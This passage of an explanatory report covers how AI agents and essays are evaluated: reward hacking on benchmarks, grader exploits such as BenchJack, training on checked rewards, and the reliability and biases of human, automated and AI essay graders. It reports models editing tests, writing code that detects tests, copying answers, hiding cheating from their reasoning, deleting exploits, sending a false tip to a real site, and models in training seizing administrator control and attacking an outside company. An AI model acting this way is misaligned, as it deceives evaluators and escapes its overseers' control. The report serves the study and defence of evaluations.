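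If the task was to send a tip through the form, Claude succeeded, and an evaluator who checked the site's records for a new entry would have found one. But the tip was false. To catch that, the evaluator would have had to compare the tip with the facts or forbid submissions to real websites.

The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them in October, nearly 12 weeks later. They found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it for investigation. Evaluators can inspect and reset the database of a simulated shop after every attempt, but they usually can't do either on somebody else's website. Anthropic is changing Claude's training and has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

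### Checking side effects and the path

Zhu and colleagues recommend also checking the parts of the end state that the task should leave unchanged. τ-bench does this by comparing the whole database, whereas WebArena and OSWorld check only the parts relevant to the task. In the restaurant example, an evaluator can copy the list of reservations before the agent starts and require exactly one new entry afterwards, so a run that also books the second table on Saturday fails.

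Checking the end state is harder when the task involves a whole computer. Opening a program may update its settings, add an entry to a log or create temporary files. If the evaluator forbids every change except the intended one, even a careful agent will fail. Somebody has to decide which other changes are harmless, and if they allow too many, the evaluator could miss real damage.

A leaked card number may leave no trace in the restaurant's database or on the user's computer, so the evaluator needs a record of the agent's actions and messages to detect it. The evaluator could give the agent a made-up card number and search the record for any message that sends it to the wrong place. A similar search could catch the return that Mei Davis never confirmed, by checking whether she agreed before the agent called the return tool.

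Such rules should restrict what the agent may do without prescribing every step. If an evaluator requires the agent to open the restaurant's website, choose Friday and then enter the number of guests, an agent that enters the number first will fail even if its booking is correct. WebArena avoids this false rejection by checking the result instead of the sequence of actions.

*OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) checks the path an agent takes by dividing more than 300 computer tasks into over 2,800 subgoals. AI judges decide which subgoals the agent has met, using a method based on more than 67,000 human annotations. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on OSWorld-Pro and 83.4% on OSWorld. The main purpose is to find where agents go wrong, such as by clicking in the wrong place or taking actions that don't help with the current subgoal. An agent could meet every subgoal and still leak a card number, so evaluators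 who want to prevent harm also need to check for forbidden actions.

Whether an agent misled the customer is harder to check with a fixed rule. A program can confirm that the agent mentioned a €20 cancellation fee, but it would find the same amount in "there is a €20 fee" and "there is no €20 fee". A person or an AI judge has to read the conversation and compare it with the restaurant's terms.

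## Models that satisfy the check without doing the task

Reward hacking means scoring well on a check without doing the task the check is supposed to measure. Most of the false acceptances in earlier sections were accidents, such as a wrong database query that happened to return the right rows. Reward hacking instead comes from searching for high scores. A system that tries many things and keeps whatever scores best will keep an exploit as readily as a good solution, as the AI CUDA Engineer did with its memory exploit.

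In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing video game, rewarding it for the points it earned rather than its place in the race. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recalls that the boat sped in circles collecting power-ups instead of completing the race. Points may be a fair measure of how well people race, because someone trying to win collects them along the way, but they stopped being one once the agent pursued them directly. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once it becomes a target.

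A check that is accurate on honest attempts can still greatly overstate how many tasks a system solves. Suppose a check accepts 1% of wrong outputs, and a system solves 40% of its tasks. The system scores 40.6%. If it then finds a trick that always passes and uses it on half of the tasks it can't solve, its score rises to 70.3%. The check is still as accurate on honest attempts, but the evaluator's 1% estimate no longer applies because the system now produces a different kind of wrong output.

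### Hacking in ordinary tests

In June 2025, METR reported that recent models, including OpenAI's o3, were hacking its tests without being asked to. According to Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, the hacking rate reached 100% on certain tasks in RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, where the model could see the scoring function. One RE-Bench task is to speed up a script that trains another model while keeping the resulting weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) nearly the same. According to *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench Reward Hacking Results*, the evaluator times the script and compares its weights with those from the original. A model can therefore copy the finished weights and skip the training.

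METR also tested whether instructions would help. Rogero reproduces the results:

| Instruction | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Original prompt | 80% |
| A request to keep to the approach that the designer probably had in mind | 95% |
| A request not to cheat | 80% |
| A request not to reward hack | 70% |
| A request to avoid shortcuts because Alzheimer's researchers will use the work | 70% |

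The figures are all multiples of 5%, so METR may have used as few as 20 runs per prompt. In that case, the differences between the prompts could easily be due to chance. But none of the instructions came close to stopping the behaviour.

Hacking was much rarer on SWE-bench Verified, where agents can't see the tests. CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models, searched its own logs for cheating in November 2025. In one attempt at each of 498 tasks, OpenAI's o3 passed two by looking up a newer version of the code. OpenAI's o4-mini passed five with code that satisfied the tests but clearly didn't fix the problem. Successful cheating was relatively rare on most of CAISI's benchmarks, but attempts were much more common. For example, some models edited the test files, which had no effect because the evaluator restores those files before grading.

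A patch can be functionally correct and still make the score misleading if the model copied it from a newer version of the project or remembered it from training. NIST therefore defines cheating in evaluations by whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood or intended.

Copying can raise a score considerably. The developers of IQuest-Coder-V1 claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench, but Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* that the model copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' stored history. Without those answers, its score would be about 61%, although the model might have solved some of those tasks without copying.

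In June 2026, cheating left METR unable to give a reliable estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimate depends on how METR treats those attempts:

- If they count as failures, the time horizon is about 11.3 hours.
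- If they count as successes, it is more than 270 hours, which is beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure.
- If METR discards them, it is 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure or a success means assuming whether the model could have done the task honestly. Discarding these attempts avoids that assumption but leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR doesn't consider the figures from any of the three methods robust. OpenAI's system card, the document that accompanies the model's release, also acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results", as quoted by R&D World.

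In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five models on hacking tasks. Each model had to find a hidden string in a simulated system without breaking certain rules, such as a ban on attacking other systems. The share of runs with a cheating attempt, successful or not, ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The true rates may be higher because AISI used a language model to find the attempts, and it may have missed some. AISI found no clear trend between capability and cheating, and thinks that a model's training matters more.

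### Tasks designed to reveal hacking

With ordinary tests, somebody has to decide whether each suspicious pass was a hack. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this by changing the tests in coding tasks to contradict the specification, so that a model can't pass honestly. In one task, a function that counts certain whole numbers in a range should return 2 for one input, but the altered test expects 3. Other tasks keep the original test and add a second one that expects a different result for the same input. The prompt tells the model to follow the specification and to stop and explain if the tests are wrong, so any pass violates the instructions.

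GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered test and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of the altered tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming problems. Some models edited the tests despite being told not to. Others wrote code that detected the test and returned the output needed to pass it.

These percentages don't apply to ordinary benchmarks, where a model that can solve the task has less reason to cheat. A pass also doesn't prove that the model meant to deceive. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 was supposed to make Django stop using two outdated setting names. It wrote code that still preferred an outdated name, as the altered test required, and justified this as backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had misunderstood the task or invented an excuse.

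*SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks that are possible but easy to fake. An agent has to move an entire software project to a new technology, for example by rewriting a C library in Rust, without changing what the software does. The tests take their expected results from the original software, so an agent that returns it unchanged passes every test, and adding more tests of the same kind can't prevent this.

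Hong and colleagues therefore had a language model read the old and new code and judge whether the agent had really migrated the code. Of 520 runs by eight models, 118 passed every fixed test, and the judge rejected 30 of those. Typical ways to fake a migration include copying the old code into a file with a new extension and writing a thin layer in the new language that passes all the work to the old code.

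In five of the 30 runs, the agent did translate the C library into Rust, but it worked line by line and kept the manual memory management, so the new version lacked the safety that was the reason for the migration. The judge was also somewhat strict. When two researchers reviewed 156 runs, they disagreed with it on 16, and in 14 of those they accepted a migration that it had rejected. The clear cases still show that tests of behavior can't check a requirement about how the software is built.

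### Weaknesses that could be exploited

In April 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, reported that a program built to attack benchmarks had beaten eight well-known ones without solving any of their tasks. According to Buntz, it scored about 100% on six of them, 98% on GAIA (a test for general assistants) and 73% on OSWorld.

In May, Wang and colleagues from the same group published a broader audit of ten benchmarks. Their tool, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to study how a benchmark grades its tasks, look for known kinds of flaws, and write an exploit. The exploit must work through the benchmark's official procedure, using only information and actions available to a model during the test. BenchJack got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks and reported 219 flaws.

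Most of the exploits came from two kinds of flaw. Sometimes the agent and the grader shared an environment, so the agent could change something the grader used. In other cases, the grader relied on a report that the agent could alter. For instance, SWE-bench restores its original test files before grading, but a submission could still change how the results were reported.

These audits show that the grading was insecure, but they don't show that any company's published score came from an exploit. BenchJack could read each benchmark's code in advance, and its only goal was to get a high score without doing the tasks. In an ordinary test, a model is usually asked to fix a bug, and CAISI's logs suggest that models seldom cheated successfully in such tests in 2025.

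There is better evidence that some scores are inflated because agents look up answers. IQuest-Coder-V1 is one example, and Rogero cites another from Cursor, which makes a coding tool. In June 2026, Cursor had a language model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. It classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved a known solution. That is far above the rate in CAISI's logs, but Cursor reviewed a newer model on a different benchmark, and the reviewing model may have made mistakes. Looking up a fix is much simpler than tampering with a grader, so the 63% doesn't measure how often models do what BenchJack did.

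### Training on checked rewards

AI companies also use automatic checks to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a check scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour behind high scores more likely. Test suites are attractive for this because they can grade huge numbers of attempts for little money. But if a check has a flaw that distorts benchmark scores, a model trained with that check can learn to exploit the flaw.

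A simplified example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a model tries a hack in 1% of its attempts, and the hack always passes. Its honest attempts pass 10% of the time. Out of 1,000 attempts, 10 hacks and 99 honest solutions pass, so hacks make up about 9% of the passes. If the next version of the model imitates only the passing attempts, it will hack about 9% of the time. If its honest success rate stays at 10%, hacks will make up 50% of its attempts after the second round and 91% after the third. Real training changes a model more gradually and also improves its honest work, but it still favours the hack because the hack passes more often.

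*The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, lists shortcuts that coding agents can take under such rewards, including copying published fixes and tailoring code to the visible tests. Rogero reports that when the Qwen team blocked certain GitHub actions, agents tried other commands to get around the block. The team found that monitoring and penalising particular patterns during training reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it.

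Rogero also describes a more serious case at OpenAI, where models in training exploited an internal software management system for more than two months in 2026, at first to exchange messages and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July. The company removed the models' access, fixed the flaws they had used and continued training. Days later, the models got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and benchmarks, apparently to find answers to their tests.

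A study that Anthropic published in November 2025 suggests that learning to hack tasks can also affect how a model behaves elsewhere. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a model information about ways to hack coding tasks, then used reinforcement learning to train it on tasks from Anthropic's training that could be hacked in those ways. The model learned to hack them and, according to Rogero's summary, also became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research, although nobody had trained it to do those things. Further training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

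The researchers had more success with inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. The model still hacks, but because it is following instructions, training doesn't teach it to break rules in general. Rogero notes that researchers don't fully understand why this works and have found gaps in it. It also doesn't make the check more accurate. A developer who uses it still has to find the hacks and fix the tasks, or the model will keep getting rewarded for work it hasn't done.

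The Anthropic study shows that a faulty check can cause harm beyond a misleading score, but not how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers deliberately gave their model vulnerable tasks and information about hacks.

### What the defences cost

The most direct defence is to keep the agent away from the grader and the answers. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes hiding each project's history until grading and blocking access to GitHub. It warns that more powerful models may find other ways to game the test. Cutting off the internet entirely would be safer, but CAISI allowed access so that agents could install the software they needed. Without internet access, the evaluator has to install everything in advance, and the test no longer measures how an agent works online.

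Isolation is hard to add to a benchmark that wasn't designed for it. When Wang and colleagues had a coding agent repair the ten benchmarks, the repairs stopped almost all of the original exploits, but BenchJack then found new ones. The share of tasks it could hack fell by more than half on only four benchmarks, which had better designs to begin with. Three rounds of repairs brought that share below 10% on all four and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld, though those two may still have exploits that BenchJack didn't find. The other six would need to be redesigned, and scores on the new versions wouldn't be directly comparable with the old ones.

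Hiding the tests works well against models that edit them or write code to suit them, and it reduced cheating to near zero in the ImpossibleBench experiments. It also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks, because models, like programmers, use tests to find their mistakes. These scores recovered when the models could read the tests but not change them, but the models could then still write code that recognised a test.

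Better instructions are easy to add, but their effect varies. A strict prompt reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% on contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks, but only from 66% to 54% on the SWE-bench tasks. The prompt told the model to stop and explain the problem, which may be why it worked better than METR's requests not to cheat. Zhong and colleagues then gave models a way to end the task and ask for human help. This reduced GPT-5's rate on the SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

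An evaluator can also read the transcripts, the records of what the agent did. AISI does this by hand for all the capability results it publishes, which slows its work. CAISI (2025) had too many transcripts for that, so it used several language models to score each one for signs of cheating, and people confirmed the successful cases. Language models miss a lot of cheating on complicated tasks, and the runs they miss still count as successes. In the ImpossibleBench experiments, they caught 86–89% of the cheating on short problems but only 42–65% on the SWE-bench tasks.

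AISI found that models didn't reliably admit to cheating when asked, and that they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't reveal the cheating either. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of unauthorised actions in 40% of cases. An agent may also remove the evidence. Wang and colleagues mention an Anthropic report of a model that deleted its exploit after using it. *Truthgate* (2026), a follow-up to ImpossibleBench, therefore keeps a signed log of every tool call where the agent can't reach it, along with its own test results and a comparison of the files.

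Sometimes the evaluator has to change what the task requires. SWE Refactor Bench does this by making the migration itself a condition of success. Hong and colleagues wrote 136 criteria for the 20 projects, and the judge assessed each criterion three times. For the 88 runs that passed both the judge and the fixed tests, six more agents spent up to an hour each looking for differences between the old and new software. They found at least one difference in 60 of those runs. This check is much stronger than the fixed tests alone, but it costs more to run and depends partly on a language model's assessment of the code.

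## Essays, where "good" has no agreed test

The judge in SWE Refactor Bench had to decide whether the agent had really moved the software to the new technology. Whether an essay is good is a much vaguer question, and Huyen uses essays as the example of a task with no well-defined objective.

Sorting programs can be written in different ways and still pass the same test, because they all have to produce the same list. Essays have no such shared answer to check against. Suppose a teacher asks a class whether their town should ban cars from its centre. One student argues from air-quality data, another describes crossing the centre in a wheelchair, and a third argues that the question ignores the villages that depend on the town. All three essays could be good, but a reader who cares most about evidence may prefer the first, and one who cares most about style may prefer the second. The judgment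 also depends on what the essay is for, which the teacher may not have said. An essay that would persuade the town council might do little to show that the student had read the assigned chapter.

### How much readers disagree

In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, Diederich, French and Carlton (1961) studied why readers disagree by collecting grades from 53 readers on 300 papers by college freshmen. The readers were English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives, and the researchers didn't try to make them agree. There were nine possible grades, and 94% of the papers received at least seven of them, while no paper received fewer than five.

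With 53 readers, one eccentric reader can add another grade to a paper's range, so the correlation between readers is better evidence of how much they agree. The median correlation was 0.31, so one reader's grades typically accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in another's (0.31² ≈ 0.10).

Average grades are much steadier, because readers' individual quirks partly cancel out. If the grades of every pair of readers correlate at *r*, the average grades of *k* readers should correlate with those of another *k* readers at *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). For ten readers and *r* = 0.31, that is 3.1/3.79, or about 0.82. This fits with what Diederich and colleagues found, which was a substantial core of agreement among their readers about the papers' merit.

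They also found five "schools of thought" among the readers. *Paul B. Diederich?* (Haswell, 2014) lists the corresponding qualities as ideas, mechanics, organization, wording and flavor. A reader who values ideas and one who values mechanics can both be consistent and still disagree about a clever essay full of spelling mistakes. So a panel's average score depends on who the readers are, however many there are.

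### What rubrics and training change

Exam boards reduce disagreement by telling readers what to look for. Diederich turned the five factors into a rubric, a written list of criteria. Readers scored each of its eight items on a five-point scale, and the scores were weighted and added up. Boards also train their readers and use more than one per essay. Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, describes the procedure for a set of essays from the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. At least two trained raters scored each essay from 1 to 5. If their scores were within a point of each other, the testing company averaged them. Otherwise, it brought in a third rater.

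Professional markers usually agree better than Diederich's readers did. On compulsory courses in UK psychology degrees, the correlation between first and second markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93, according to 1997 figures cited in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026). The essays, grading scales and readers all differ from those in Diederich's 1961 study, so the comparison doesn't show how much training or rubrics affect agreement.

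A score is reliable if another reader would give roughly the same one, and valid if it reflects the quality it is supposed to measure. Agreement between readers makes a score reliable but doesn't make it valid. For example, two readers who grade essays by word count will agree perfectly, however good or bad the essays are. A rubric can even make scores more reliable but less valid. If it has no criterion for humour, readers will stop disagreeing about how much credit a funny essay deserves for it, because they will all give none.

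Haswell recounts that later critics accused the 1961 study of this kind of reduction, and one wrote that it "set out to simplify and standardize" the evaluation of writing. Diederich had intended the scale as a common vocabulary to help teachers resolve their differences, not as a way to give each paper a single score.

### Grading by proxy

Automated essay scoring began in the 1960s with Project Essay Grade, led by Ellis Page at the University of Connecticut. In *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (1967), Page distinguishes between "trins", the intrinsic qualities that a reader cares about, and "proxes", the measurable proxies for them. Apt word choice is a trin, and the share of uncommon words is a prox for it. The system worked in four steps:

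1. At least four teachers graded each of 272 essays by high-school students.
2. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, and a program measured 30 proxes in each one.
3. A statistical procedure called regression found the weights for the proxes that best predicted the teachers' grades.
4. The program used those weights to grade new essays.

Average word length correlated with the teachers' grades at 0.51, and variation in word length at 0.53. Commas (0.34) and essay length (0.32) also correlated with higher grades. Apostrophes (−0.23) correlated with lower grades about as strongly as spelling mistakes (−0.21), perhaps because students who used contractions wrote less formally. Together, the 30 proxes correlated with the grades at 0.71.

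Page then printed the correlations between five judges (four teachers and the computer) on 138 new essays and invited readers to guess which judge was the computer. The correlations ranged from 0.44 to 0.61, and readers could not identify the computer from the table. Yet Page acknowledged that the program largely ignored word order. Reversing the order of the sentences in every paragraph would make an essay stop making sense without changing the program's counts.

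Page had teachers rate 256 essays on five traits, with eight teachers per essay. The proxes predicted the creativity ratings about as well as the ratings for ideas, although critics had expected the computer to fail on creativity. The program could predict the teachers' average creativity rating without detecting anything creative in an essay. The teachers also agreed least about creativity. The reliability of their pooled ratings was 0.72 for creativity and 0.85 for mechanics, which by the formula above implies correlations between individual teachers of only about 0.24 and 0.41.

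The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the TOEFL and the GRE graduate admissions test, later built e-rater on the same principle. *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018) lists nine features in the 2014 version, including grammar errors, sentence variety, rare vocabulary and word length. Regression again combines them into a score. A 2016 version added three more features, including a measure of the text's coherence.

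### Quadratic weighted kappa

Researchers usually measure a machine's agreement with human graders by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). It compares the actual disagreements with those you would expect if you shuffled the machine's scores at random among the essays. It also squares each difference, so a three-point error counts nine times as much as a one-point error:

QWK = 1 − (average squared difference observed) / (average squared difference expected by chance).

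The usual formula also divides every squared difference by a constant, which cancels out. A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose a teacher and two programs score five essays from 1 to 6:

| Essay | Teacher | Program X | Program Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 6 |

Program X is one point off on four essays and right on one, so its average squared difference is 4/5 = 0.8. The average expected by chance comes from pairing each of the teacher's five scores with each of X's five. The 25 squared differences add up to 60, so their average is 2.4, and X's QWK is 1 − 0.8/2.4 = 0.67. Program Y is one point too high on every essay, so its average squared difference is 1. The average expected by chance is 5, so Y's QWK is 1 − 1/5 = 0.80.

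Subtracting one point from each of Y's scores would make them all match the teacher's, but no such adjustment can fix X's, because X scored the essays too close to the middle of the scale and gave B, C and D the same score. Y's scores have a correlation of 1 with the teacher's even though every one is wrong, so correlation would not reveal the error. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), a review of the research, prefers QWK to correlation for this reason.

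Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, give 0.70 as the level of agreement required for operational use. Human raters reached 0.745 with each other on ASAP 2.0, a collection of essays by American students in grades 6 to 10.

### The 2012 contest

In 2012, high scores on this measure made automated grading look like a solved problem. Scoring essays by hand is slow and expensive, so many school systems used multiple-choice questions on state tests instead. The Hewlett Foundation offered $100,000 for essay-grading software in a contest on the data-science website Kaggle. The best entry reached a QWK of about 0.80 with the human scores. *Hewlett Automated-Essay-Grader Winners Announced* (Quillen, 2012) reports that the members of the three winning teams had backgrounds in fields such as particle physics and data analysis.

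A month earlier, the foundation had published a study finding that existing automated graders could replicate human scores. Les Perelman of MIT, the best-known critic of automated scoring, objects in *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner* (2024) that the study never defined the writing ability it was supposed to measure, and that half of its samples were single paragraphs. *Automated Essay Scoring and NAPLAN*, a report critical of plans for automated scoring in Australia, adds that the machines did best on four sets of answers that human markers had graded only for content. High agreement on those sets is poor evidence that the machines could judge writing.

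### Perelman's nonsense essays

In 2014, Perelman and three undergraduates tested whether an essay needs to make sense to get a high machine score. They wrote the BABEL Generator, a program that takes up to three keywords and produces grammatical-looking nonsense full of long, rare words. One of its essays includes the claim that "theater is the most fundamental amygdala of humanity". In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (2020), Perelman reports submitting 38 such essays to ETS's online practice site for the GRE, where e-rater gave 16 of them the top score of 6.

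Length seems to have helped, since 14 of those 16 essays had between 950 and 999 words. Perelman also mentions that Mark Shermis, an advocate of automated scoring, had run the Gettysburg Address through several early systems. The 271-word speech received only 2s and 3s.

ETS's own researchers confirmed the weakness on a much larger scale. Cahill and colleagues generated 106,239 BABEL essays, and the 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5. The 2016 version scored them somewhat lower, but still much higher than they deserved. The researchers point out that in high-stakes tests such as the GRE, an essay goes to more human raters when e-rater's score is far from a human's. A nonsense essay would therefore be unlikely to keep its high score there, whereas the practice site had no human rater.

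Cahill and colleagues also trained a detector, which correctly classified all 41,260 essays in their test, about half of which BABEL had generated. It flagged fewer than a hundred of 434,656 real exam essays, and human raters had given nearly all of those the lowest scores or no score. ETS received a patent on the method in 2023.

Perelman replies that the detector solves a problem that doesn't exist, because nobody can run BABEL in an exam room. But a student can memorise long words and pad paragraphs, and the detector would probably miss that. Other ETS research suggests that vocabulary alone has a limited effect. When researchers replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, 80–90% of the scores stayed the same. However, 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay, as Perelman notes, so the experiment doesn't show what a well-coached student could achieve.

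### Language models as graders

A language model would easily recognise a BABEL essay as nonsense, and it can grade from a rubric without being trained on graded essays. But its agreement with human graders varies widely. Rangel and Davalos cite a review of 65 studies in which QWK ranged from 0.00 to 0.97. In *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (2025), every model had a QWK between −0.04 and 0.02 on university students' essays. Models came closer to human graders in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), where they were off by an average of about 3 to 5 points on a scale from 0 to 27. For the younger students, who were in 9th grade, the models' total scores fell within the range of the human graders' scores more than half the time.

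Rangel and Davalos had 18 open-weight models grade 1,000 essays from ASAP 2.0 using the official rubric. None reached 0.70 agreement with human scores, and the best, GLM-5.2, reached 0.604. Four Anthropic models graded only 50 of the essays. The best of these, Claude Fable 5.1, reached 0.748, which is as high as the agreement between human raters, but with so few essays the true value could be anywhere from 0.59 to 0.85.

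On the full set, each downloadable model was within one point of the human score for 82–95% of the essays. Human raters gave 85% of these essays a 2, 3 or 4, so a program that gave every essay a 3 would also be within one point 85% of the time, even though its QWK would be zero.

All 18 models scored essays closer to the middle of the scale than human raters did, as Program X had. The models gave an average of 4.00 to essays that human raters had scored 6, and 2.15 to those scored 1. Corsi and colleagues found the same pattern when GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked 761 psychology assignments from three British universities on a 100-point scale. When human markers placed two assignments ten points apart, the models placed them only about three points apart. The models undermarked first-class work by an average of 12 points and overmarked work below 50 by about the same amount.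 A model like this could help a teacher find typical essays, but it is least accurate when deciding who fails and who gets a first.

Corsi and colleagues tried 27 prompts per model. Neither giving the models the university's full rubric nor telling them to avoid bunching the marks improved any model's accuracy. Averaging the three models' marks was no more accurate than using the best single model, because they tended to make the same mistakes. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that a mark is right. All three erred in the same direction on 63% of the assignments, compared with the roughly 19% expected if their errors were independent.

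The best QWK was 0.616 at Cambridge, 0.420 at Nottingham and 0.345 at Manchester Metropolitan, so a successful trial at one university is weak evidence of how well the models would mark at another. The models also seemed to respond more to surface features than human markers did. Of 33 features, such as vocabulary and sentence complexity, 20 correlated reliably with the models' average mark, compared with five for the human marks. Averaging may explain part of the difference, because it reduces noise and makes correlations easier to detect.

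### Essay length beats the models

Rangel and Davalos also tried grading by length alone. They used 100 essays with human scores to set word-count cut-offs for each score, then applied those cut-offs to the other essays. This reached a QWK of 0.688, higher than any of the 18 models. The models had not seen any graded essays, but length also did better than the three best models' average score after the same adjustment (0.621).

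Length and the models' scores worked best together, with a QWK of 0.758. In one trial, the formula was:

score = −6.91 + 0.57 × (average of the three models) + 1.39 × ln(number of words),

where ln is the natural logarithm. One essay had 610 words, and all three models gave it a 3. The formula gives about 3.7, which the cut-offs turned into a 4. The human score was 5.

This grader agrees with human raters about as well as they agree with each other, which is the usual standard for success. But doubling an essay's length adds 1.39 × ln 2, or 0.96, to the result. A student who knew the formula could gain almost a whole point by padding, as long as the models didn't give the padded essay a lower score. The high agreement was measured on essays by students who didn't know that length counted, so it may fall once students find out, which would be another example of Goodhart's law.

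### Bias by writer group

A grader can agree well with human raters overall and still favour some writers. Gayed tested a version of Google's Gemma 3, fine-tuned for grading, on 12,100 TOEFL essays by speakers of 11 languages. Its agreement with human raters, measured by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), was 0.702. Within each of the low, medium and high bands assigned by human raters, the model scored speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish 0.2 to 0.3 points higher on a five-point scale than speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. It moved 52% of the European writers' low-band essays to a higher band, but only 34% of the East Asian writers'.

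This could be bias, or the European writers may have been nearer the top of each band. The public data contains only the bands, so Gayed can't tell which. The mix of languages in the training essays doesn't seem to be the cause. The model trained on about as many essays by Korean speakers as by Spanish speakers, but it scored the Korean speakers below average for their band and the Spanish speakers above.

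*Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) adds some evidence of bias. The model's scoring errors for non-native speakers were larger when it correctly identified them as non-native. However, the essays that most clearly reveal a writer's background may also be hard to grade for other reasons.

Older systems had biases too, though not always the same ones. According to Perelman, ETS found that, compared with human raters, e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China more than half a point higher and African Americans' essays lower. ETS researchers suggested that some Chinese students had memorised long passages at coaching schools. A human rater may notice that such a passage is slightly off topic, but e-rater detects only its well-formed English.

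### What AI judges prefer

AI judges also show biases when they compare two AI-written texts. Huyen describes three that researchers measured in 2023:

- Position: many judges favour the answer they see first, whereas people tend to favour the last.
- Own output: Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 favoured its own answers with a 10% higher win rate, and Claude-v1 with a 25% higher one.
- Length: Wu and Aji found that GPT-4 and Claude-1 preferred answers of about 100 words with factual errors to correct ones of about 50 words.

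These models are long out of date, so the figures may not apply to current ones. An evaluator can detect position bias by showing the judge each pair in both orders and checking whether the verdict changes. Using a judge from a different company avoids direct self-preference, but Corsi and colleagues' results show that models from different companies can share other errors.

The preference AI judges show for longer chatbot answers doesn't seem to extend to the essay results from 2026. In ASAP 2.0, essay length had a correlation of 0.73 with human scores but only 0.42 with the typical model's scores. The models gave the shortest essays higher scores than human raters did, and the longest ones lower scores. But grading a student's essay against a rubric is different from choosing between two chatbot answers. In a timed exam, a longer essay often means that the student had more to say, whereas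 a chatbot can lengthen an answer without adding anything. The preference for length can therefore vary by task, and an evaluator has to measure it for each one.

Creative writing is harder still to evaluate because readers disagree more about it. Huyen cites a 2023 study of creative tasks by Saito and colleagues in which an AI judge almost always chose the longer of two texts when it was twice the length of the other. People also favored the longer text, but much less strongly. In *Art or Artifice?* (2024), Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues had creative-writing experts and language models apply the same 14 yes-or-no tests to 48 stories. None of the models' verdicts correlated positively with the experts'. Newer models may do better, but even perfect agreement would show only that their verdicts match those experts' taste.

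### Requirements that anyone can check

Essays can still have some functional objectives. If an assignment asks for 1,500 words on the 1918 influenza pandemic, citing at least five published sources, a program can count the words and a library catalogue can confirm that the sources exist. Checking the sources matters with AI-generated text. Huyen mentions lawyers who submitted false evidence that an AI system had made up.

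A person or an AI judge has to read a source to check whether it supports the sentence that cites it. In an essay about a pandemic, the date of the first recorded case can be right or wrong, but historians may disagree about where the pandemic began. A checker who accepts only one answer about the origin would reject some good essays.

Requirements like these work best as a minimum, like the blockers in FrontierCode. An essay with an invented source can fail for that alone, but 1,500 words of accurate, properly cited facts in random order would pass every check. Evaluators can add more criteria, as experts do in the rubrics for workplace tasks covered in the next section, but somebody has to judge a criterion like "the argument is convincing".

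### Measuring what readers learn

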